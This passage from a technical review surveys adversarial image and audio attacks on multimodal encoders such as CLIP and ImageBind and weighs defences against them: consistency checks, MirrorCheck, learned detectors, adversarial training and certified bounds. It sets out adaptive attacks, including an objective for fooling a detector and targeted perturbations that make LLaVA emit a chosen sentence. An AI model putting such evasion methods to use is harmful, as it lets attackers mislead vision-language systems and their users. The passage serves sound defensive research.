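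JPEG-resistant illusions averaged 0.78 on ImageBind. Zhang and colleagues write that the evasion attack "defeats this defense, too", because these values overlap with those of clean images. But a detector can be useful despite the overlap if it catches enough illusions at a false-alarm rate the defender can accept. The study does not include the detection curve needed to judge this.

### An estimate of how many illusions the check would catch

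The averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate, on the assumption that similarities in each group follow a normal distribution. Let the defender accept false alarms on 5% of clean images. The threshold then lies 1.645 standard deviations below the clean average, and the share of JPEG-resistant illusions below it is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{clean}}-1.645\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{illusion}}}{\sigma_{\text{illusion}}}\right)$$

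where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ an average and σ a standard deviation. For the comparison with a JPEG copy on ImageBind:

$$\tau=0.878-1.645\times0.04=0.813,\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.813-0.730}{0.08}\right)\approx 0.85$$

For the comparison with a blurred copy:

$$\tau=0.749-1.645\times0.09=0.601,\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.601-0.645}{0.09}\right)\approx 0.31$$

By this estimate, the check would still catch about 85% of JPEG-resistant illusions on ImageBind with the JPEG comparison, but only about 31% with the blur comparison. The same arithmetic for AudioCLIP gives about 93% with JPEG and 89% with blur. If the check may flag only 1% of clean images, the ImageBind estimates fall to about 75% with JPEG and 12% with blur.

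These figures are estimates. Zhang and colleagues report the standard deviations to only two decimals, and that rounding alone could put the first estimate anywhere from about 81% to 89% and the second from about 27% to 36%. Similarities can't exceed 1, so the distributions are probably lopsided, and the estimate for the stricter threshold is very sensitive to the shape of the tail. Still, the figures don't support the claim that this attack defeats the check in general, because the result depends heavily on the choice of alteration.

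JPEG copies expose even illusions built to survive JPEG, because the attack required the compressed image to lie near the target but not near the uncompressed image. Both versions can therefore match the target and still differ from each other. An embedding with a cosine of 0.4 to the target is about 66° from it, so two such embeddings can be up to 133° apart.

For the same reason, these illusions say little about a determined attacker. Zhang and colleagues did not optimise them against the detector itself. A direct attack would add the missing requirement to the objective:

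$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\theta(T_k(x+\delta)),\theta_{\text{text}}(y)\big)+\lambda\,S(x+\delta)$$

The weight λ sets the trade-off between consistency and closeness to the target label y. An attacker can compute or approximate the gradient of every term, and averaging over random alterations is standard practice. Past results with classifiers suggest that such an attack would lower the detection rate considerably, perhaps while reducing alignment further. The study leaves open how far the detection rate would fall.

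### The same check in front of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a question or instruction, and answers in text. Many use CLIP's image encoder or a related one, so attacks on the shared embedding space also work on them. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) put the consistency check in front of three small models: LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and Qwen3-VL.

The system makes ten copies of each image with large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression. It encodes the copies with the original in one batch and flags images using a threshold that allows 5% false alarms. An image that passes goes straight to the model. For a flagged image, the model describes the original and all ten copies, and the system compares the descriptions. If they disagree too much, a larger language model writes a single description from the points most of them share.

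Kadvil and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 photographs from MS COCO, using three attacks. It correctly passed 93–96% of clean images and caught between 91% and 99.9% of attacked ones, depending on the model and the attack. It also repaired most of the damage, measured by how similar each description was to a correct human caption. For LLaVA, one attack reduced the similarity score from 0.722 on clean images to 0.268, and the defence restored it to 0.716.

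Flagging a harmless image delays it but does not block it. The undefended LLaVA model took 1.8 seconds per description, and the check raised this to 1.9. A flagged image that went through every stage took 22.9 seconds. When 95% of the images were clean, the average was 3.8 seconds, and only about 57% of the flagged images had been attacked. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, a service with a million uploads a day, almost all harmless, would flag about 40,000 harmless images and need over 230 hours of extra computing a day. The threshold also depends on the type of image. When Kadvil and colleagues applied the MS COCO threshold to Flickr8k photographs, the system flagged more clean images.

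One of the three attacks, M-Attack, hints at what a better-informed attacker could do. It applies random crops while building the perturbation, which makes the result less sensitive to cropping. A crop-only version of the defence did not help against it, with LLaVA scoring 0.359, compared with 0.360 without any defence. Blur alone gave 0.707, and the mixture of alterations gave 0.673. Kadvil and colleagues take this as a reason to mix several kinds of alteration. Mixing helps against an attacker who prepared for one alteration, but an attacker who knows the mixture can average over all of it. The study did not optimise an attack against the detector itself, so the high detection rates come from attacks that were not designed to pass its check.

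### MirrorCheck and regenerated images

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, compare the image with a new picture instead of an altered copy. The method has three steps:

1. The vision-language model describes the image.
2. A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from the description alone.
3. One or more image encoders embed both pictures, and the system flags the original if their average cosine similarity is below a threshold.

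If an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog so that the model describes a concert, the picture generated from that description will show a concert, and the encoders should place the two pictures far apart. In a randomised version, the system draws the text-to-image model and the encoders from a larger collection for each check and adds fresh random noise to the encoders' weights, so that the attacker cannot know the exact networks in advance.

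Fares and colleagues compared MirrorCheck with other detectors in twelve combinations of model and attack. The table gives the share of images that each detector classified correctly. Half the images were clean, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | What it compares | Range over the tests | On MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Descriptions of the image and a simplified copy | 51–65% | 54% |
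| CLIP similarity | The image and its description | 51–62% | 51% |
| CIDER | Match between image and text, before and after removing noise | 77–87% | 85% |
| JailGuard | Answers for the image and altered copies | 79–89% | 85% |
| DPS | Answers for the image and cropped copies | 81–95% | 85% |
| MirrorCheck, fixed | The image and a regenerated picture | 66–98% | 66% |
| MirrorCheck, randomised | The same, with random models and noise | 67–99% | 67% |

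A version of MirrorCheck came first in nine of the twelve tests, tied in one and lost in two. Comparing the image directly with its description worked poorly, which makes sense because an attack on this kind of model is designed to make the two match.

Despite these accuracies, the method also raised many false alarms. Fares and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated clean from attacked images, which a defender can't do without examples of the attack. Even with this advantage, the fixed version with five encoders flagged roughly 9–22% of clean images, depending on the model and the attack, which is too many for a system that rejects whatever it flags.

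### What happened when the attacker knew about MirrorCheck

Fares and colleagues argue that an informed attacker faces a contradiction, because the attack has to change the image's meaning enough to produce a false description, yet keep the image similar to the picture generated from that description. These requirements conflict only if the encoders used to measure similarity represent the image's content as people perceive it. Those encoders are CLIP models too, and an attacker can move the photograph of a dog towards "concert" in their embedding spaces as well. An image that lies near a picture of a concert in all of these spaces passes the check.

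This happened when Fares and colleagues attacked a model called UniDiffuser. With the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32, the average similarity between attacked images and their regenerated pictures was 0.807, higher than the 0.750 for clean images. Using this encoder alone, MirrorCheck classified only 37% of the images correctly. The researchers use several encoders because the attacker may have used one of them to build the attack.

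They ran two adaptive attacks. Gradients can't pass through a text description because it consists of separate words, so they trained a small network to carry the captioning model's internal signal straight to the picture generator. They trained it on data from 34,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack could then use gradients through the whole system, averaged over the random choices. Detection accuracy was over 98% with seven or more encoders, but the test used only ten pairs of image and target. Even if a detector catches all ten attacked images, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74%, the lower bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

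The other adaptive attack, which Fares and colleagues report in an appendix, pursued a slightly different objective and did much better. When the attacker knew all of the encoders, MirrorCheck's accuracy was 55–75%, depending on how many encoders it used. With random noise in the weights, it was 50–85%. If half of those images were clean, as in the main experiments, 50% is no better than guessing. When two of the encoders were unknown to the attacker, accuracy was 80–90%. Against this stronger attack, which is the one a defender should plan for, much of MirrorCheck's protection depends on keeping the encoders secret, although Fares and colleagues describe the detector as robust in both tests. The adaptive images were weaker in one respect, since the descriptions they produced were less similar to the attacker's target than those from ordinary attacks.

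MirrorCheck is also slow. Fares and colleagues measured about 15 seconds per image: 0.2 to describe it, 5 to generate a new picture and 10 to compare the two. Generating the picture in 10 steps instead of 50 cut the total to 1.2 seconds, with a small loss of accuracy. *VLMShield* (2026), which presents a competing detector, reports 3.19 seconds for MirrorCheck's detection step on its own equipment.

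The method is also hard to apply to a search engine that stores only embeddings, because the engine has no description from which to generate a picture. It could generate one directly from the ImageBind embedding, but such pictures often don't match the true label even for unaltered photographs, so a check based on them would probably raise many false alarms.

### Detectors that learn from examples of attacks

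More recent detectors often combine a consistency score with other signals, or replace it with patterns learned from attacked images. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure how strongly an image matches a fixed set of general text prompts. The resulting profile includes the average similarity S(x), how the matches spread over broad subjects, how far they depart from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image changes slightly. A small network then uses the whole profile to classify the image as clean or attacked. Other methods, such as GeoDetect, test whether the embedding lies unusually far from those of clean images, without making copies.

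A detector that learns from examples may face attacks that don't resemble them, a risk that a plain consistency check avoids. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) criticises earlier detectors, including MirrorCheck, for tests that often left out the latest attacks and stayed within fixed datasets. It introduces SAEgis, which adds a sparse autoencoder to a vision-language model. The autoencoder is a network that represents the model's internal activity using a few of 32,768 learned features. SAEgis monitors the 256 features that respond most to attacked images and flags an image when unusually many of them are active, with the threshold set for 2% false alarms on clean images.

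One set of tests took the examples and the test images from different collections, such as everyday photographs and medical images. A simpler detector based on average internal activity had been almost perfect within one collection, but here only about 70% of the images it flagged were real attacks. For SAEgis with features from several layers, that figure mostly stayed above 90%. SAEgis had more trouble when the attack changed. Among features chosen using an older attack and tested on newer ones, those from the layer that passes image information to the language model became much less useful, while those from the first layer of the image encoder still worked well.

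### Audio

Zhang and colleagues attacked sounds as successfully as images, but tested both defences only on photographs. The detection rates for MirrorCheck and the other detectors above are also for images, so they do not apply to audio.

The consistency check needs only an encoder and a way to make copies of the input with harmless changes. For sound, a defender could use MP3 compression, faint noise or small shifts in time. MP3 would be the closest counterpart to JPEG, since it also rounds frequency coefficients. The defender would have to measure clean recordings to set a new threshold, and the two encoders in the study might behave differently, since ImageBind turns sound into a spectrogram and AudioCLIP takes the sound wave directly. With a perturbation bound of 0.005, the attack produced the attacker's label for 93% of recordings on AudioCLIP and 13% on ImageBind. Because the bound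 applies to a different representation of sound in each encoder, these figures don't show which one is more robust to changes that a listener would notice.

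## 2022–2026: Training CLIP's image encoder on adversarial inputs

Filters and consistency checks leave the encoder unchanged, so perturbations can still fool it. Adversarial training changes the encoder's weights so that small perturbations move its embeddings less. In image classifiers, this approach held up best against adaptive attacks. Since 2022, researchers have applied it to CLIP's image encoder, at first by briefly fine-tuning the already trained encoder and later by training new encoders on billions of adversarial images.

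In each training step, the training program first runs a few iterations of projected gradient descent against the current encoder, searching for the perturbation within ε that most increases the loss. It then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed input. Because this changes the encoder, the next step needs a new attack.

### TeCoA and FARE

Mao, Geng and colleagues proposed TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, in 2022. It trains attacked images to match their text labels. Let φ be the image encoder, ψ the frozen text encoder, and t₁ to t_K the labels of ImageNet written as short sentences. For an image x with the label y, the loss is

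$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))\big)}$$

This loss resembles CLIP's own training loss, but z is an attacked image and is always contrasted with the same ImageNet labels. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) defines a similar loss for the text encoder.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) describes two weaknesses of TeCoA. Training compares images only with ImageNet's labels, so it can distort the embeddings of anything those labels don't cover. The training loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so the length can drift. This does no harm in zero-shot classification, but vision-language models such as LLaVA use the embedding without normalizing it.

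Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), needs no labels and no text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and pulls the embedding of the attacked image back to where the original encoder placed the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The clean image is itself one of the permitted values of z, so a small loss also means that clean embeddings have hardly moved. The existing text encoder or language model can then stay in place. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that, for every text t,

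$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|}\right)\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|$$

If the embedding moves by 5% of its length, for example, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 0.1. The proof works for any two vectors, so the same limit applies to the embeddings of an attacked image and its clean original. The limit is useful in a shared embedding space because it holds for whatever text the attacker chooses as the target.

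### Accuracy of the fine-tuned encoders

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP's image encoder, with both methods, then tested zero-shot classification on ImageNet and 13 other datasets. Their attacks had access to the encoder's weights, and any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The perturbation bound used in training follows each encoder's name.

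| Encoder | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: 2/255 | ImageNet: 4/255 | Other 13: clean | Other 13: 2/255 | Other 13: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

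TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. FARE's advantage on the other datasets is mainly in clean accuracy. With training at 4/255, FARE leads by half a point under the stronger attack, but that lead comes from PCAM, a set of tissue images with only two classes. Both encoders get about 50% on PCAM without any attack, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, both average about 31% at 4/255.

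Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. It makes two passes through ImageNet, about 2.6 million images in total, while CLIP's original training processed 12.8 billion. Each image takes more compute during fine-tuning because the attack runs for ten steps before each weight update. The fine-tuned encoder has the same size and structure as the original, so inference takes no longer.

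Many studies have used even smaller perturbations. The original TeCoA experiments used a two-step attack at 1/255 for training, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) still uses 1/255 and 2/255 for training and testing, whereas researchers usually build illusions and hubs at 16/255. FARE has become a common point of comparison, including for CLIPure, which corrects embeddings once they reach the shared space.

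### Training on billions of attacked images

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, suspected that fine-tuning on ImageNet makes an encoder fit that dataset too closely. They trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start. It uses CLIP's contrastive loss, L_con, over a batch of images x and captions y:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ L_{\text{con}}(x+\delta,\,y)$$

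The attack alters images to make them match the wrong captions in the batch. This is closer to an illusion than TeCoA's attack is, because the captions cover far more than a fixed list of labels. But any wrong match counts as success for the training attack, while an illusion is meant to produce a particular one.

The training data came from DataComp-1B, a collection of images and captions from the internet. Wang and colleagues first trained the text encoder on clean data and then froze it. To save computing time, they began with 5.12 billion images of 112 × 112 pixels and two attack steps each. They continued with 512 million images of 224 × 224 pixels and three attack steps, then 128 million of 336 × 336 pixels and four attack steps. The bound was 4/255 until the last stage, which used 8/255.

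The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent. Wang and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 1,000 random images per dataset, so their figures for FARE differ slightly from those above.

| Dataset | Original CLIP: clean | FARE, 4/255: clean | FARE, 4/255: attacked at 4/255 | ΔCLIP: clean | ΔCLIP: attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 74.8 | 60.0 |
| Car models | 77.9 | 63.8 | 12.7 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
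| Aircraft models | 31.6 | 22.0 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 30.4 |
| Flower species | 79.2 | 58.0 | 12.2 | 77.0 | 66.8 |
| Satellite images | 62.6 | 18.2 | 11.1 | 37.8 | 5.0 |

ΔCLIP is far more robust than FARE on four of the five datasets, and its clean accuracy is close to or higher than the original CLIP's. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because ΔCLIP also uses a larger network (ViT-H/14), larger images and different training data. Satellite images remain a weak point, perhaps because they are so unlike most captioned pictures on the internet.

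ΔCLIP also does well in ordinary search. It ranked the right image first for 49.2% of MS COCO captions, compared with 37.1% for an original CLIP model with the same image size. Wang and colleagues report no search results under attack.

Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The model processed more than 2,000 times as many images as FARE. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. The defence adds no step at inference, but ΔCLIP needs more computation per image than ViT-L/14 because it is larger.

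Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA around publicly available encoders of this kind. The best-performing encoders, called AdvXL-CLIP here, were trained on attacked images and captions at web scale, without later fine-tuning on ImageNet. The researchers used a strong attack at 8/255 and scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and is unrelated to the detector CIDER.

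| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-CLIP, ViT-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The ViT-L encoder in this table is the same size as the one in FARE, so the large gap can't come from a bigger network. The baselines did not include ΔCLIP, so there is no direct comparison with it.

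Most of the protection comes from the encoder. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA on attacked images but kept the original CLIP encoder, its caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on clean images and to zero on attacked ones. Wang and colleagues tried the same, and their model stopped working entirely. Malik and colleagues also got better results by freezing a robust encoder while training the rest of LLaVA. Updating the encoder too lowered the caption score on attacked images from 43.5 to 35.1.

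They conclude that adversarial pretraining on images with text is the critical factor, and that scale alone is not enough. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because their main example of a network trained on images with class labels alone was also much smaller and was trained only on ImageNet.

Changing encoders also causes problems for anyone with an existing embedding space. FARE is designed to stay close to CLIP's space, but ΔCLIP has its own, where embeddings stored by another encoder are useless. Malik and colleagues trained a linear map from robust encoders into CLIP's image space as a quick test of which encoders would work well in LLaVA. The encoders with web-scale pretraining on images and text kept much of their zero-shot accuracy after this step, even under attack, but the attack was limited to 1/255. A search engine that adopts any robust encoder should also re-encode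 its gallery, because a hub stored earlier keeps its old embedding. Sounds and thermal images still need their own robust encoders.

### How far an illusion has to turn the embedding

Classification accuracy doesn't directly show whether an encoder would stop illusions. A rough requirement follows from the angles between embeddings. In the ImageBind measurements of Zhang and colleagues, an unaltered photograph had an average cosine of 0.089 with an unrelated label and 0.288 with its own. These correspond to angles of 84.9° and 73.3°:

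$$\arccos(0.089)-\arccos(0.288)\approx 84.9^\circ-73.3^\circ=11.6^\circ,\qquad \cos(11.6^\circ)\approx 0.98$$

Rotating an image's embedding 11.6° directly towards a target makes the image match the target as well as an ordinary photograph matches its own label. To prevent this only by limiting how far embeddings move, an encoder would have to keep the cosine similarity between every image's clean and attacked embeddings above about 0.98. In AudioCLIP, related pairs are only slightly closer than unrelated ones, so the same calculation gives 4.5° and a required cosine of 0.997.

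A straight turn is not quite the cheapest way to change the label, because it may also bring the image closer to the text of its true label. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derive the exact limit for two competing texts. If the clean image has cosine a_y with its own text and a_k with the other text, and the two texts have cosine ρ with each other, the order can't change as long as the clean and attacked embeddings have a cosine above

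$$\gamma=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

With ρ = 0.219, the average between MS COCO captions in ImageBind, γ is 0.987, a turn of 9.1°. ImageNet labels all begin with the same words, so they are probably closer together. With ρ = 0.5, γ is 0.980 and the turn is 11.5°. The target must also score higher than every other label, which can require a larger turn.

These worst-case calculations assume that the attacker can turn the embedding in any direction, but an attacker might be able to turn it 20° in some directions and only 3° towards the target. An encoder that falls short of 0.98 may therefore still resist many illusions. The numbers come from ImageBind's ordinary encoder, and related pairs may have different cosines in a robust encoder's embedding space.

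Malik and colleagues measured how far attacks moved the features that LLaVA receives. With the original CLIP encoder, clean and attacked features had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, or an angle of 58°. With their robust encoder and adversarial training of LLaVA, the average was about 0.95, or 18°. An 18° shift is still larger than the 11.6° that is enough to create an illusion in the worst case.

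The comparison is loose because Malik and colleagues took the measurement after the layer that translates image features for the language model, and their attack aimed to spoil captions rather than match a particular target embedding. Their main captioning attacks also used bounds of up to 8/255, half the usual bound for illusions. Adding random noise to the image raised the cosine for ordinary CLIP from 0.53 to 0.71, which is much further from the requirement.

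Universal hubs have to travel further. An image's average cosine with a set of captions is its cosine with their mean direction, multiplied by the length of their mean vector. In ImageBind, this length was 0.454 for the MS COCO captions. If an image starts with an average cosine of 0.089 and has to reach the 0.311 of true image-caption pairs, it must turn from 78.7° to 46.8° away from the mean direction:

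$$\arccos\!\left(\frac{0.089}{0.454}\right)-\arccos\!\left(\frac{0.311}{0.454}\right)\approx 32^\circ,\qquad \cos(32^\circ)\approx 0.85$$

By this estimate, an encoder that kept every attacked embedding at a cosine of 0.95 would stop a typical photograph from becoming a strong universal hub, though it might not stop an illusion. The attacker can make the task easier by starting with an image already unusually close to the captions. Concept-specific hubs need a smaller turn if the attacker starts with a picture related to the concept. The estimate mixes averages from two datasets, so it shows only that robust encoders have a better chance against universal hubs.

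### Certified bounds on the embedding

A certified bound caps how far any attack within specified limits can move the embedding, whereas a measured displacement comes from one attack, and a better attack might move the embedding further. Zhang and colleagues objected that existing guarantees were designed for classification and could not be applied directly to an encoder used for many tasks. Xia and colleagues have since given a guarantee for the embedding itself.

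Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and averages the resulting embeddings, each scaled to length 1. Let Ŝ be a score between 0 and 1 that measures how well the embedding withstands this noise. It equals (1 + c)/2, where c is the average cosine between the clean embedding and its noisy versions. If the attacker changes the image by a Euclidean distance of at most d, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the cosine between the averaged attacked embedding and the clean embedding is at least

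$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\hat S)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)-1$$

provided that Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) is greater than d/σ. Xia and colleagues left CLIP's weights unchanged. They placed a small denoising network in front of the encoder and another network behind it to make the embeddings less sensitive to noise. With σ = 0.5, they could guarantee a cosine above 0.5 for changes up to an average distance of 0.455, compared with 0.101 without the extra networks.

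That distance is tiny compared with the usual attacks on embeddings. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Changing each by 16/255 gives a Euclidean distance of

$$\frac{16}{255}\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 24.3$$

This is more than 50 times the certified distance. Even a change of 1/255 in every value comes to 1.5.

The guaranteed cosine is also too low to exclude illusions. The average distance of 0.455 implies a typical Ŝ of about 0.943, for which the formula guarantees a cosine of only 0.89 even when d is zero. The same calculation for the other encoders and noise levels never gives more than about 0.94, so the certificate can't reach 0.98 for a typical image, however small the attack.

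The method withstood actual attacks better than its guarantee requires. Under a strong attack by someone with full knowledge of the system, 98% of CLIP embeddings kept a cosine above 0.5 at a distance of 2, but only 5.4% did at a distance of 8. Unlike adversarial training, smoothing slows inference, because the encoder must process many noisy copies of each image. Xia and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image to estimate Ŝ for their guarantees.

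### Fine distinctions and the choice of ε

Zhang and colleagues expected adversarial training to reduce accuracy partly because an encoder that learns to ignore small changes may also lose the small differences between similar objects. They had no measurements for CLIP-like encoders, but the fine-tuning results support their expectation. Clean accuracy in classifying car models fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE at 4/255 and to 37.9% with TeCoA. For aircraft models, it fell from 31.8% to 22.0% with FARE and to 11.8% with TeCoA.

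ΔCLIP shows that this damage is avoidable. It recognises car and aircraft models better than the original CLIP and keeps most of that accuracy under attacks of size 4/255. It is harder to tell how much accuracy ΔCLIP lost by being trained for robustness. OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, which had no adversarial training, reaches 89.6% on car models, so much of ΔCLIP's gain over the original CLIP could come from better training data. Measuring the loss would require an otherwise identical model trained on the same data without attacks, and Wang and colleagues do not report one.

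Zhang and colleagues argue that no single limit on the size of a change is right, based on changes of about 0.3 of the brightness range, far above the bounds used for training. Between 2/255 and 8/255, there is a gradual trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Raising FARE's training bound from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered average clean accuracy on the 13 datasets from 67.0% to 61.1%, but raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 20.5% to 32.4%.

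The same pattern appears in Δ²LLaVA, a version of LLaVA that Wang and colleagues built on ΔCLIP and then trained on attacked images. Raising the bound in that last stage from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered the clean caption score on MS COCO from 116.6 to 108.6. It also reduced the success rate of targeted attacks at 16/255 from 20% to 3.3%.

The objection seems to become relevant well below 0.3. When Wang and colleagues attacked Δ²LLaVA at 16/255, some of the altered images seemed to contain parts of the attacker's target sentence as visible writing. An encoder trained to ignore every change of this size might therefore also ignore faint but genuine detail, such as pale lettering on a wall. An attack that has to write its message into the picture is easier for a person to notice, but that helps only if someone looks at the image. An attacker who expects nobody to look can exceed 16/255 anyway.

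### What is known about attacks at 16/255

None of these studies tested a robust encoder against illusions or hubs at 16/255, and no other known study has. The closest evidence comes from targeted attacks on LLaVA, in which the attacker alters an image to make the model output a chosen sentence.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested these attacks with six target sentences on 25 images each, using 10,000 attack steps per image. The attacks always succeeded against the original CLIP and never against the robust TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255. Attacks with only 500 steps were much less successful, so a shorter test would have made the encoders look safer than they were.

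Results conflict at 8/255. Wang and colleagues' attacks on LLaVA with FARE succeeded only 1.7% of the time, while Malik and colleagues found that the same kind of attack largely succeeded. Malik and colleagues used twice as many attack steps, different target sentences and a version of FARE retrained for larger images, and any of these could explain the difference.

At 16/255, Wang and colleagues tried six target sentences on ten images each. The attack succeeded in 100% of attempts with the original CLIP, 65% with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA. TeCoA's captions were also worse, so they suspect its rate was lower because its descriptions depend less on the image. Δ²LLaVA, trained at 8/255, produced the attacker's sentence in 3.3% of attempts, but its descriptions became much less accurate under attack.

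Part of that last result comes from training the language model, a component that a search engine doesn't have. Without this extra training, LLaVA with the ΔCLIP encoder was more vulnerable at 16/255, and attacks using one of the target sentences succeeded on 90% of the images. The encoder alone is therefore not a reliable defense at this attack strength.

These rates can't be converted into success rates for illusions. Making a language model write an exact sentence is in one way harder than moving an image's embedding closer to one label than to the others. But an attacker can also alter more vectors in LLaVA, which uses a separate one for each patch of the image. Zero-shot classification and search use a single vector for the whole image, and FARE's training directly protects that vector.

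*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests robust CLIP encoders on image-to-image search, which is closer to how a search engine works. It finds no significant loss of accuracy under attack, and most of the attacked queries in its examples still returned a similar image. But the attacker altered the query at 4/255 only to push its embedding away from the clean one, whereas a hub attack alters an item in the gallery to pull its embedding towards many text queries.

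A direct test would be easy to run because Schlarmann and colleagues have published their robust encoders, and Zhang and colleagues have published the code for their illusions.

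## 2025–2026: Robust encoders for audio, thermal images and video

A robust image encoder protects only against altered images, because ImageBind and similar models have a separate encoder for each kind of input. An attacker who can't fool it with an altered photograph can upload an altered sound instead, if the service accepts sound. Two studies from 2025 tried to protect the other encoders. Both report large gains, but one probably tested only attacks that weren't designed to get around its defence, and the other achieved little for sound.

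Attackers can also alter text. *Robustness in Both Domains* trains CLIP's text encoder on altered texts and reports better search results under attack than with ordinary CLIP. Some newer models use one encoder for several kinds of input, which leaves fewer encoders to defend. *Omni-C* (2026) describes a single encoder for images, sound and text. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) uses one network for images, video and sound, and slightly outperforms the best audio-only model on AudioCaps, a standard test of audio search. Adversarial training on images would also change how such a network handles sound, which could improve or worsen its performance. The two defences below were built for separate encoders.

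### How vulnerable each kind of input is

Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, compared ImageBind with two related models: LanguageBind, which aligns every other kind of input with text, and UniBind, which aligns all inputs with descriptions from large language models. They attacked the models with AutoAttack, which combines four methods, but used only two of those methods on thermal images because these images have just two labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

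| Input | Model | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | ImageBind | 73.1 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| | LanguageBind | 75.4 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| | UniBind | 82.9 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Sounds (ESC-50) | ImageBind | 57.1 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| | LanguageBind | 94.7 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| | UniBind | 70.6 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Thermal images (LLVIP) | ImageBind | 80.0 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 15.4 |
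| | LanguageBind | 80.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 16.2 |
| | UniBind | 72.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Video (MSR-VTT) | LanguageBind | 43.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | UniBind | 34.7 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| 3D point clouds (ModelNet40) | UniBind | 71.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Event-camera data (N-ImageNet) | UniBind | 12.7 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that non-visual inputs are especially vulnerable. This is true of point clouds, but at 2/255 all three models kept slightly more accuracy on sounds than on photographs. The thermal images have only two labels, "person" and "background", so guessing would give about 50%. An accuracy of 16% therefore means that the attack made the model wrong far more often than chance. Oddly, UniBind's accuracy on video hardly falls between 2/255 and 8/255, which can mean that the attack isn't getting useful gradients.

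### A corrective network behind frozen encoders

To defend UniBind, Liao and colleagues left its encoders and class embeddings unchanged and added a small network h, called a projection head, behind each encoder φ. The head first learns to return clean embeddings as they are, by minimising

$$\|h(\phi(x))-\phi(x)\|_2^2$$

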